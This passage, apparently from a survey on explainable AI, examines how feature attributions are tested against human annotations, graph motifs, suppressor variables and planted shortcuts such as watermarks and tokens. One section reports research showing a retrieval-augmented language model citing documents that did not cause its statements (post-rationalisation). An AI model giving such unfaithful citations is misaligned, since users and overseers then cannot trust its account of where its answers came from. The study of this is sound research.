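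Participants generally preferred heatmaps to explanations based on named concepts, and Kazmierczak and colleagues list LIME and SHAP among the kinds of explainer people tended to favour. FullGrad, a gradient-based method, got the highest ratings. Heatmaps for ResNet50, an older network, were rated higher than those for vision transformers or CLIP. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest this is because many explainers were developed with ResNet50 in mind.

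Ratings are expensive, so the researchers also trained a program to predict them. Across CLIP models of four sizes, the predicted ratings fell as model size increased for explainers that use the network's internal activations, but not noticeably for LIME and SHAP. This finding is tentative because the program is only a rough substitute for a person. On the question about how the participant would explain the class, its agreement with the participants' most common rating was at most 0.47 on weighted κ, compared with 0.85 for a single participant.

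Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the program to see what happens when heatmaps are chosen only to please people. They adjusted RISE to favour heatmaps with high predicted ratings. In one example, ignoring the classifier's output altogether raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. Some of the resulting heatmaps highlighted areas that had not been prominent before and left out others that had.

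### Finding evidence and agreeing with experts

Annotations are the right reference when the user wants to find evidence and doesn't mind how the model reached its answer. A researcher checking whether a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial may have to search an article of nearly 5,000 tokens. A highlighted passage is useful if it contains the result, and comparing it with a doctor's annotations tests whether it does. Precision among the top few passages is then a more useful measure than the area under a whole curve, since few people will read to the bottom of the ranking.

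The natural alternative to using an explainer to find evidence is to train a model to do it. On FEVER, a pair of BERT models that DeYoung and colleagues trained on the annotators' rationales matched the annotated passages with an F1 of 0.835, while the best of the three explainers beat a random ranking by less than 0.05. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that people who need evidence and have annotated data should train an extractor. This won't always work. The same design scored 0.052 on BoolQ, where the documents are about ten times as long.

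Annotations can also be used to measure how well explanations agree with experts, and the chest X-ray study shows how to do this. A heatmap that overlaps a radiologist's outline by half could be poor or excellent, depending on how much a second radiologist's outline would overlap the first. Experts may differ considerably on small or irregular areas of disease. ERASER reports figures for both human agreement and random rankings. On CoS-E, annotators agreed with a κ of 0.62, but two of the three explainers did worse than chance.

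## What a match with annotations shows about the model

Agreement with human annotations supports an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness, which depends on what the model used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that people and models can reach the same prediction in different ways. Researchers often treat a good score on a benchmark such as ERASER as evidence that an explainer is faithful, but this assumes that the model relies on the annotated evidence in each input.

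### How a perfect explainer can lose

Suppose a classifier detects a disease on chest X-rays. On 70% of the images its output depends only on the lesion, and on the other 30% it depends only on a tag that identifies the hospital. A radiologist has outlined the lesion in every image, and an explainer scores a hit if its top-ranked point falls inside the outline.

| Explainer | Hits the outline | Right about the model |
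|---|---|---|
| Perfect explainer | 70% | 100% |
| Same, but wrongly points to the lesion on a third of the tag images | 80% | 90% |
| Lesion detector that never runs the classifier | 100% | 70% |
| Tag detector that never runs the classifier | 0% | 30% |

The second explainer is wrong about one image in ten, and each mistake raises its score. The lesion detector scores highest, although it has no access to the classifier.

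A score of 70% doesn't show that an explainer is perfect either. Suppose the model used the tag on 30 of 100 images and the lesion on the other 70. An explainer that pointed to the lesion on all of those 30 and on 40 of the 70 would also score 70%, but it would be right about the model on only 40 images.

If the classifier used the lesion every time, the perfect explainer and the lesion detector would both score 100%, and both would correctly show what the classifier used. But the detector would produce the same heatmaps for a classifier that relied entirely on the tag.

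Some published explainers behave a little like this detector. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess, but many explainers' heatmaps still showed the digit, much as they did for a properly trained network. Those heatmaps would have scored well against annotations that marked the digit's strokes as evidence. Only two of the explainers fully passed both this check and a similar one that randomised the network's weights. Failing the weight check doesn't prove that an explainer always ignores the model, since a later analysis cited by Chaszczewicz attributes such failures to particular combinations of explainer, network and task.

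### Where evidence and reliance separate

The hospital tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data without being real evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues note that a text classifier could likewise do well by using grammatical quirks that happen to correlate with the label but that no annotator would think to mark.

Researchers can misjudge what a model uses even when they built the shortcut into the data themselves. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues made a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Their model was accurate when it saw only the background, so they took the background to be the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. These results don't show which of the two the model uses when it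 sees the complete picture.

Any fixed reference is a problem when a model can rely on any one of several pieces of evidence. Suppose a model returns 1 if it detects either the animal or its usual background, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both an attribution of zero. Shapley values, with a baseline that contains neither, are 0.5 for both. For a model that uses only the animal, they would be 1 for the animal and 0 for the background. The annotator marks the animal in both cases, so the annotation can match at most one of these models.

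Incomplete annotations cause similar errors. If a model relies equally on four negative passages in a film review but the annotator marked only the first, a perfect explainer puts 25% of its attribution on the marked passage. An explainer that always highlighted the first negative passage would probably score much better, regardless of which passages the model used.

A model can even rely on the absence of a feature. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model could use only the top edge and predict "negative" whenever that edge is empty. Someone annotating a negative image would mark the watermark at the bottom, but the correct attribution is to the empty strip at the top.

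Not every explainer can attribute the output to the empty strip. Suppose the model outputs 1 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and the two classes are equally common. If absent features take their values from random images in the dataset, the average output is 0.5 and the empty strip gets +0.5. If the baseline is an image with no watermark, the model also outputs 1 for the baseline, so every feature gets zero.

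### Pitfalls in graph benchmarks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes or whole graphs by passing information between neighbouring nodes, one step per layer. To test explainers for these networks, researchers often generate random graphs and plant a small pattern, called a motif, that determines the label. The program that generates the graphs records exactly which nodes belong to the motif, so the annotation has no careless errors or omissions.

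Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that comparisons with such a motif can still mislead, because the trained network may not use it. According to Chaszczewicz, the pitfalls they identify include bias terms, redundant evidence, trivial explanations, and networks that are poorly trained or badly suited to the task.

A bias term lets a network predict one class by default. If one motif marks class 0 and another marks class 1, the network can learn to detect only the class 1 motif and predict class 0 whenever that motif is missing. A faithful explainer will then not find the class 0 motif.

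Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) show this happening in *DT+GNN*, a paper that Faber co-wrote. They train a GNN and replace its internal calculations with small decision trees, so that people can read how it reaches a prediction. In one of their datasets, BA-2Motifs, the task is to tell whether a graph contains a cycle or a "house" (a five-node motif). The network's final rule counts the nodes it has identified as part of a house and predicts "house" if there are at least five and "cycle" otherwise. It classifies every test graph correctly without having learned to recognize a cycle. In the examples they show, all the nodes of a house receive high importance, but only one node of a cycle does. If the two classes are equally common, an explainer that marked every house node and no cycle nodes would have a recall of only 50%, even though it described the network correctly.

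When evidence is redundant, part of a motif is enough for the right answer. In another dataset, Tree-Cycle, the network has to identify nodes in cycles attached to a balanced binary tree. Apart from the root, only cycle nodes have exactly two neighbours, so the network that Müller and colleagues examined checks whether a node's neighbours have exactly two neighbours of their own. It does this in two layers, before information from the whole cycle could have reached any one node. The reference includes the whole cycle, so an explainer that highlights all of it gets credit for nodes that had no effect on the prediction.

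Trivial explanations are the graph version of the lesion detector, because they can match the annotations without consulting the network. If the motif always lies next to the node whose label is being explained, highlighting the nearest nodes will find it. Personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from that node reaches them, may find it too. Chaszczewicz reports a 2022 comparison by Amara and colleagues in which such simple baselines almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the early synthetic datasets. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that even picking a random node or edge can recover some references.

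A poorly trained network may not have learned to use the motif, so a low score may reflect the network's failure instead of the explainer's. The network's architecture can also make the output depend on nodes outside the motif, as when a layer averages over all of a node's neighbours.

Molecules have no planted motif, so researchers choose the reference from chemistry. For the MUTAG dataset, several papers treat a nitro group, NO₂, as the correct explanation for why a molecule causes mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG has this group, so it can't distinguish those that cause mutations from those that don't. A simple rule that counts each atom's neighbours is 89% accurate. Part of the confusion may arise because some papers use a different dataset, Mutagenicity, and call it MUTAG.

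To avoid these pitfalls, Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. In the infection task, the network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one, and the reference is the path between them. If there is only one shortest path, every edge on it is needed, because removing any of them changes the distance. The saturation task tests whether explainers can handle evidence against the predicted class.

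They tested several gradient-based explainers and two graph explainers, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. According to Chaszczewicz, the graph explainers did poorly, the gradient-based ones had mixed results, and none mastered all three benchmarks. These failures are stronger evidence against the explainers than failures on the older datasets, because the networks had fewer ways to solve the tasks without using the reference.

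*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* reports that explainers also fail on graphs with large reference explanations. This could be a weakness in the explainers, but a large motif also gives a network more opportunity to make its prediction using only part of it. The result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which nodes the networks used.

### Suppressor variables

Even a model that makes no mistakes can rely on a feature that isn't evidence for the label. A suppressor variable, like the translucent watermark on half the cat and dog photographs, is unrelated to the label but helps a model remove noise from other features.

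A model with two features shows the problem. Let the label z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be noise with mean zero that is independent of z. The features are x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, and the model returns x₁ − x₂. The noise cancels, so the output is always z.

Both features have a mean of zero, so each one's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its value. If z = 1 and n = 2, then x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The attributions are 1 × 3 = 3 and −1 × 2 = −2, which add up to the output of 1.

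x₂ alone gives no information about the label, but the model needs it. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, guessing the label from the sign of x₁ is right 69% of the time. Using x₂ as well raises the accuracy to 100%.

Someone marking the evidence for z would mark only x₁, but x₂ has the larger attribution in 40% of cases. For example, if z = 1 and n = −3, the attributions are −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. An explainer that calculated the attributions perfectly would score only 60% in a pointing game. Conditional Shapley values reduce the credit to x₂ but don't eliminate it. In the first case, where z = 1 and n = 2, they are about 0.82 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂.

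Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised this problem in 2014, when they showed that linear models in brain imaging can give large weights to measurements unrelated to the condition being predicted. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2022), Wilming, Budding and colleagues developed a benchmark for the problem. They also proposed the criterion of statistical association with the label, and Clark and colleagues' 2026 paper on feature salience builds on that criterion.

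Researchers built images that combine a signal pattern that depends on the class, a distractor pattern that doesn't, and random noise. The two patterns overlap in some pixels. A linear classifier can use the pixels that contain only the distractor, called suppressors, to remove the distractor from the overlap. They tested LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other explainers, and found that most could not distinguish important pixels from suppressors. In 2023, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a classification problem with two features and correlated noise, and found that most of the explainers they studied gave some credit to the suppressor.

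*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the benchmark to tasks that a linear model can't solve. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-square blocks used in Tetris, and the pixels of the relevant shapes are the reference. One of the four tasks is linear. In another, the shapes move and rotate; in a third, they multiply the background instead of being added to it; and in the fourth, they determine the class only in combination. Some backgrounds are smoothed noise, which creates suppressors because pixels just outside a shape share noise with those inside it.

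The explainers often did no better than random attributions or simple edge-detection filters. They also produced very different heatmaps for different types of network trained on the same task. Two networks that solve a task in different ways should have different attributions, so this variation is not necessarily an error, though Clark, Wilming and Haufe present it as a risk of misinterpretation. The edge filters do not use the network, so their good performance relative to the explainers means that agreement with the reference at least partly measures how well a method finds shapes.

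The model uses x₂. If a faulty sensor reported x₂ as 5 instead of 2, the output would fall from 1 to −2 and the predicted label would flip. Haufe and colleagues count any credit to x₂ as an error because x₂ is not associated with the label, but an attribution of zero would hide the model's dependence on it. Calling x₂ uninformative is also misleading, because that is true only when x₂ is considered alone. If you know that x₁ is 3 and then learn that x₂ is 2, you can work out that z is 1.

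Zhou and colleagues also want explainers to ignore features that are independent of the label, arguing that relying on them can only harm performance. This is reasonable for their example, a white border added to random images, but it does not hold for x₂, which raises accuracy from 69% to 100% despite being independent of the label.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that crediting suppressors makes attributions less useful for scientific discovery, choosing what to intervene on, and diagnosing faults in models and data. The argument works for interventions, because changing x₂ in the world would not change z. It is weaker for diagnosing faults, since an engineer needs to know that a broken x₂ sensor will ruin the predictions. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should state precisely what problem an explainer is meant to solve before they design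 or test it.

### Correct citations that are not faithful

Language models that answer questions from retrieved documents often cite them as they write. A citation is a coarse attribution, because it names one part of the input as the source of a statement. The usual test is whether the cited document supports the statement, which resembles checking an attribution against an annotation.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this property correctness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite a document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation. The answer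 and the citation would look the same if the model had taken the fact from the document, so comparing them can't reveal whether it did.

Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the usual one for feature attributions because it also requires correctness. By analogy, an attribution that credits a hospital tag could never be faithful, because the tag doesn't support the diagnosis.

To look for post-rationalisation, they tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to give grounded answers. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They then took a short statement for which the model had cited a source, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor Penguin", and appended it to a different document. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for that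 statement.

| Document to which the statement was added | Questions | Model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model judged relevant but had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers. For random documents, the 12% is 116 of the 936 cases in which it did so.

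The 12% is probably the clearest evidence, because a bare phrase at the end of an unrelated document gives the model no good reason to cite that document. The other results are harder to interpret because a relevant document that now contains the answer might influence the model, even if it offers only weak support. Wallat and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure measures how often the model cited a document they had altered, not how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

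The model's procedure may make post-rationalisation easier, because the model first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. The test also assumes that adding text to a document doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Wallat and colleagues say checking this would require examining the model's internal states, and they acknowledge that results from one model may not apply to others. But the experiment shows that a model can pick a citation by matching words, and a test of correctness wouldn't detect this when the matching document also supports the statement.

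### Can better scoring rescue annotation?

The network that detected only houses was 100% accurate, and so was the one that used only part of each cycle. These two cases weaken the defence that an accurate model has probably learned to use the right evidence. Tortorella (2025) describes the usual way to evaluate graph explainers, which starts with an annotated dataset and a GNN trained to high test accuracy. Requiring high accuracy guards against poorly trained networks, but it would not have excluded either of these two.

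High accuracy shows that a model uses the annotated evidence if the model could not achieve that accuracy without it. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of X-rays, and no classifier that ignores the lesion can be right on more than 80%. If you blank out the lesion in every image, the classifier can be right on at most 80%, so its prediction must change on at least 15% of the images. The classifier therefore relies on the lesion to some extent in those images, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it does in the rest.

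The highest accuracy possible without the lesions, 80% in this example, is usually unknown. Researchers can estimate it by training a classifier on images with the lesions removed, but a better classifier might score higher, which would reduce the amount of reliance on lesions that accuracy guarantees. On BA-2Motifs, a network that ignores cycles can be 100% accurate, so even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network relies on cycles. Instead of estimating the ceiling, Zhou and colleagues lower it by changing the training data.

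Another defence is to score only the inputs that the model classifies correctly. This removes some cases in which the model did not use the annotated evidence, and it avoids judging the explanation of a wrong prediction against an annotation of the correct label. It does little about shortcuts, because a successful shortcut produces correct predictions. In the opening example, suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time when it uses the lesion and 95% of the time when it uses the tag. It uses the lesion in 69% of its correct predictions, so the perfect explainer's score falls slightly, from 70% to 69%. If the tag were right only half the time, the score would rise to 81%. The filter helps most when the shortcut is unreliable, but a model is less likely to learn an unreliable shortcut.

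A stronger fix is to alter the annotated region first and keep only the images on which this changes the model's output. This directly tests whether the model being explained depends on that region in each image. It would exclude the graphs with cycles in BA-2Motifs, because replacing a cycle with neutral nodes still leaves a graph without a house.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that removing a feature from real data usually means replacing it with an estimate, which can introduce artefacts. For example, a grey patch over a lesion may change the output because the model has never seen a grey patch. Covering a random area of the same size gives a useful comparison, much as DeGrave and colleagues compared swapping markers with swapping random patches.

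The test can also miss real reliance. If either the animal or the background is enough for the model's prediction, hiding the animal doesn't change the prediction, and the image is dropped even though the model detected the animal. Faber and colleagues make the same objection to tests that delete one of two sufficient motifs from a graph. Dropping these images is a fairly safe error because it doesn't reward a wrong attribution, but the remaining images may be unrepresentative.

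More seriously, a change in output doesn't show that the model uses only the annotated region. If a lesion and a hospital tag contribute equally, hiding the lesion changes the output, but a perfect explainer still puts half its attribution on the tag. The suppressor example also passes the test, because setting x₁ to its average of zero changes the output from 1 to −2, yet x₂ correctly gets two-fifths of the total absolute attribution.

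Filtering also removes the cases that would best distinguish a faithful explainer from one that ignores the model. In the X-ray example, it keeps the 70% of images on which the classifier used the lesion. The perfect explainer then scores 100% instead of 70%, but so does the lesion detector. To separate them, the benchmark has to keep the other 30% and count attributions to the tag as correct on those images. Researchers can find out that the classifier used the tag only by altering parts of the image outside the lesion and measuring the effect on the output. The reference then comes from the model's behaviour, and the radiologist's outline is used only to decide where to look first.

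## Experiments that plant a feature the model must use

A researcher who controls the training data can make one feature indispensable, so that no model can be accurate without using it. The researcher then knows in advance where the attribution should fall, and nobody has to mark the evidence. The procedure has five steps:

1. Weaken the link between the original content and the label, for example by tossing a coin to decide each label.
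2. Insert a feature that goes with the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image.
3. Train a model on the altered data.
4. Check the model's accuracy on new inputs, with the feature and without it.
5. Run an explainer and measure how much of the attribution lands on the planted feature.

The dataset of dogs and birds was built without the first step, so a model could recognize the animal without using the background.

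### What the accuracy proves

Suppose coin tosses decide the labels and only the positive images have a watermark. When the model ignores the watermark, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it uses the watermark on a share u of the images and is always right on those, its accuracy is u + 0.5(1 − u). For a model that scores 95%, u is 0.9. A model that sometimes misreads the watermark needs a higher u to reach the same score, so u is at least 0.9. Removing the watermark from the test images is a second check, because accuracy should then fall to about 50%.

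Zhou and colleagues also use a weaker version, in which each label keeps its original value with probability r and flips otherwise. Without the watermark, a model's expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. The same calculation gives the minimum reliance on the watermark for a model that scores 95%.

| Labels kept (r) | Best expected accuracy without the watermark | Minimum share of images on which the model uses it |
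|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

These limits apply to expected accuracy, so a model can exceed them by luck on a small test set. With 200 test images and r at 90%, a model that ignored the watermark would have about a 0.8% chance of classifying 190 or more correctly. With coin-toss labels, the chance is negligible.

The unmarked class is harder to score because its evidence is the absence of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore score attributions on every pixel the watermark could have occupied. If the watermark can appear anywhere in a rectangle, the whole rectangle counts, on both marked and unmarked images. This is a fair test on unmarked images but a lenient one on marked images. When the watermark fills a tenth of the rectangle, an explainer that spread its attribution evenly over the rectangle would get a full score,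 even though nine-tenths of that attribution missed the watermark.

### Bird photographs

To test explainers for images, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each species in four pairs of birds that a classifier often confused. They labelled the photographs by coin toss and altered only the positive ones, in one of five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, adding random pixels to a stripe, or printing a short code as a watermark. They then trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on one pair of species and one alteration.

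Seventy of the networks scored above 95%. On these, Zhou and colleagues tested five explainers: gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The SHAP method was GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at points between the input and baselines drawn from the data. For each explainer, they measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the region the alteration could affect, and they expected it to be close to 100%.

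None of the five explainers came consistently close to perfect. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. That is roughly halfway between random attribution, which would score 40%, and a perfect score. Explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is present and predicts "negative" by default otherwise. They add that a method like LIME can easily hide an existing watermark but can't easily construct a missing one.

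SHAP also gave more credit to larger watermarks, although the network relied on small ones just as much. This is unhelpful in practice, because people can spot a large watermark without an explainer. The credit SHAP gave to watermarks rose fairly steadily as training progressed and accuracy increased. For the other explainers and alterations, the trend was weak or noisy.

The accuracy argument doesn't justify a target of 100%, because a feature can affect a model's score without changing the predicted class. Suppose a network's score is 4w + b − 2, where w is 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 if not, and b is 1 or −1 depending on the bird's colour. The network predicts "positive" when the score is above 0. The watermark always decides the sign, so the network is 100% accurate. But if both values of each feature are equally common, the interventional Shapley values are 2 or −2 for the watermark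 and 1 or −1 for the colour, so a perfect explainer would put 67% of its attribution on the watermark. Training should discourage this use of colour, which only adds noise, but with 1,000 training images per species some of it may remain. SHAP's 69% is therefore not clear evidence of error, although scores near the random level would be.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1. They calculated that if the model is perfectly accurate, the altered region should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% when r is 0.8. The credit SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but most other combinations of explainer and alteration did not show this trend.

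The expected range is questionable at high values of r. It comes from Shapley values for the model's accuracy, with a value function that lets the watermark stand in for everything correlated with it. When r is 1, the range assigns the watermark at least half the credit, even for a network that identifies every bird by its plumage and ignores the watermark. This is the copied-feature problem again, and an interventional explainer that gave the watermark no credit would describe the network correctly. The results with coin-toss labels don't have this problem.

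### Beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Each class is marked by a word that is present, so explainers don't have to attribute a prediction to a missing word.

An LSTM with an attention layer scored over 97%, so it must have used the articles. Yet in the first run they received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. A likely reason is that the attention layer weights the LSTM's internal states, not the words. Each state contains information about the surrounding words, so the network can get information about an article from the state of a neighbouring word.

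In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The other half had a single article, chosen at random and repeated throughout. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention over 11 training runs, compared with 5.9% for the uninformative ones. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, and the uninformative ones about 12.6%. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points for the 15.9% figure.

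The researchers also tested rationale models, which classify a review from selected words alone, like the two-stage models in ERASER, and these did much better. When all the articles were informative, nearly every model selected close to the best possible set of words. One model instead tended to pick the first few words of each review, and it still scored over 97% because a single article is enough to reveal the label. When only half the articles were informative, the models still selected almost only articles, but one trained by reinforcement learning often chose uninformative articles and missed informative ones. So a rationale model can select words that it does not use.

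### Planted tokens in ordinary text

Coin-toss labels make the planted feature the only useful one, which is unrealistic. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original examples and added new ones amounting to 20% of the dataset. Each new example was a copy of an existing text with made-up tokens inserted and a label set by a rule. They used three rules:

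- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two rules imitate a shortcut that other researchers had found in film-review classifiers, which largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". The 7 means little alone, and the order of the tokens matters. To keep models from treating any text with a strange token as special, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these two rules into some ordinary examples without changing the labels.

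They then checked that the models had learned the rules. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on test sets where a rule determined every label. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same test sets, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Averaged over the three rules, training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

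Mixing in ordinary text also prevents a model from learning only the token for class 0 and treating its absence as a sign of class 1, because the model still has to classify ordinary negative reviews. When a negative review contains the token for class 1, the model has to use that token to get the label right.

The check is weaker for the token-in-context rule. Every example in that test set contains the context token, so a model that ignored the context token and followed the other token would also score 100%. Training discourages this, because some ordinary examples contain a misleading token without the context token, but the reported accuracy doesn't rule out that the model does this.

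Bastings and colleagues measured precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table shows results for the short film-review extracts in SST-2, with the three rules in the order listed above.

| Explainer | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
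| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, "unknown" (LSTM) or mask (BERT) token as baseline | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbed copies | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |

The best explainer for one model could be among the worst for the other. When the shortcut was a single token, gradient × input found it every time in the LSTM but only 29% of the time in BERT. The length of the gradient vector was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one of the two tokens in the longer shortcuts.

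Implementation details mattered just as much. These models represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers), so the gradient for a token is also a vector, which the researcher has to reduce to one score. Using the vector's length instead of the mean of its entries raised precision for BERT from about 0.4 to almost 1. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

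For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the choice of baseline mattered much more than the number of steps along the path. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 changed little. LIME, however, benefited from more computation. On Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, its precision for the single token in BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 perturbed copies to 0.98 with 1,000.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple combinations of tokens in BERT. They did not test SHAP. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large reversals between models make it hard to justify naming a best explainer for text in general.

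### Objects pasted onto scenes

A planted feature can also be used to test attributions when researchers don't know everything the model uses. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compare pairs of models or images, knowing only which of the two should have more credit assigned to a feature. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images made by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene.

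One network was trained to name the object and another to name the scene. The object and scene give no information about each other, so the labels don't need to be reassigned. The object network scored 91.1%, while a network that ignored the object would score 10%. By the earlier calculation, the object network used the object on at least 90% of the images. The scene network scored slightly higher without the object (95.5%) than with it (94.0%).

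BAM has three metrics:

- **Model contrast score:** how much more attribution the pasted object gets in the object network than in the scene network.
- **Input dependence rate:** how often, in the scene network, the object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers got before.
- **Input independence rate:** how often attribution to a region changes by less than 10% when a dog-like pattern, adjusted to leave the network's outputs almost unchanged, is added there.

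The first metric guards against explainers that give every feature a low score, which would otherwise seem to avoid false credit. Grad-CAM did best on this metric among the feature attribution methods. Plain gradients did poorly on it, but they and Grad-CAM did best on the other two metrics. Most of the remaining explainers gave much more attribution to the added dog pattern in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim did not test SHAP.

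The third metric may penalize some correct attributions. If one part of the pattern raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the output stays the same even though both parts affect it. Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, so an accurate explainer would show a large increase in attribution.

They also trained a series of networks to recognize scenes, varying the number of scene types that contained a dog from one to all ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on that scene from 97% to 78%. When every scene had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. As dogs became more common, the credit Grad-CAM gave the dog fell roughly in line with this loss of accuracy, while guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, kept highlighting the dog's edges. Even when only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognized most of those forests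 with the dog removed, so a benchmark that required all the credit to go to the dog would have been wrong.

### When the user does not know what to look for

In all these tests, the researcher knows where the planted feature is. Someone checking a real model for shortcuts usually doesn't.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 explainers, including Kernel SHAP, on the dog and bird images whose backgrounds predict the label. They compared the heatmaps with a mask of the background using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Kernel SHAP scored 0.58, and most others scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

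Every explainer scored at least 0.78 against a second reference, which weighted the mask by the attribution for the background alone. The two variants that scored lowest against the first reference scored highest against this one, at 0.89 and 0.98. If the weights came from the explainer under test, as seems likely, these scores mostly measure whether an explainer gives the background the same attribution with and without an animal on it.

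The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to say on a five-point scale whether they would recommend it. With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

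In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model used the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if it moved more than 85% of these images to the planted class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

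The table compares heatmaps with a mask of the tag, again using structural similarity. In each cell, the first score is for a model that relies on the tag and the second is for a normal model shown the same tag.

| Explainer | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
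| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second scores are nearly as high as the first, and for gradients on the dog photographs the normal model scores higher. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not safely conclude that the model relied on it. With only the first scores, the explainers would have seemed to detect the tag quite well, which is a strong reason to include models that ignore the planted feature in any such benchmark.

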